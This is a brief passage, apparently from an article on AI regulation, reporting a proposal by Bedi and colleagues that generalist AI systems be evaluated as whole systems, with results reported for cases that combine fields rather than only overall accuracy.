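Bedi and colleagues want regulators to require evidence of how a whole system performs rather than rely on the accuracy of its components. For a generalist AI, overall accuracy would not be enough either, because a good average can hide poor handling of conflicts, as it did in the diet study. Developers would also have to report results for cases that combine fields, judged by criteria written by people who understand the combination.
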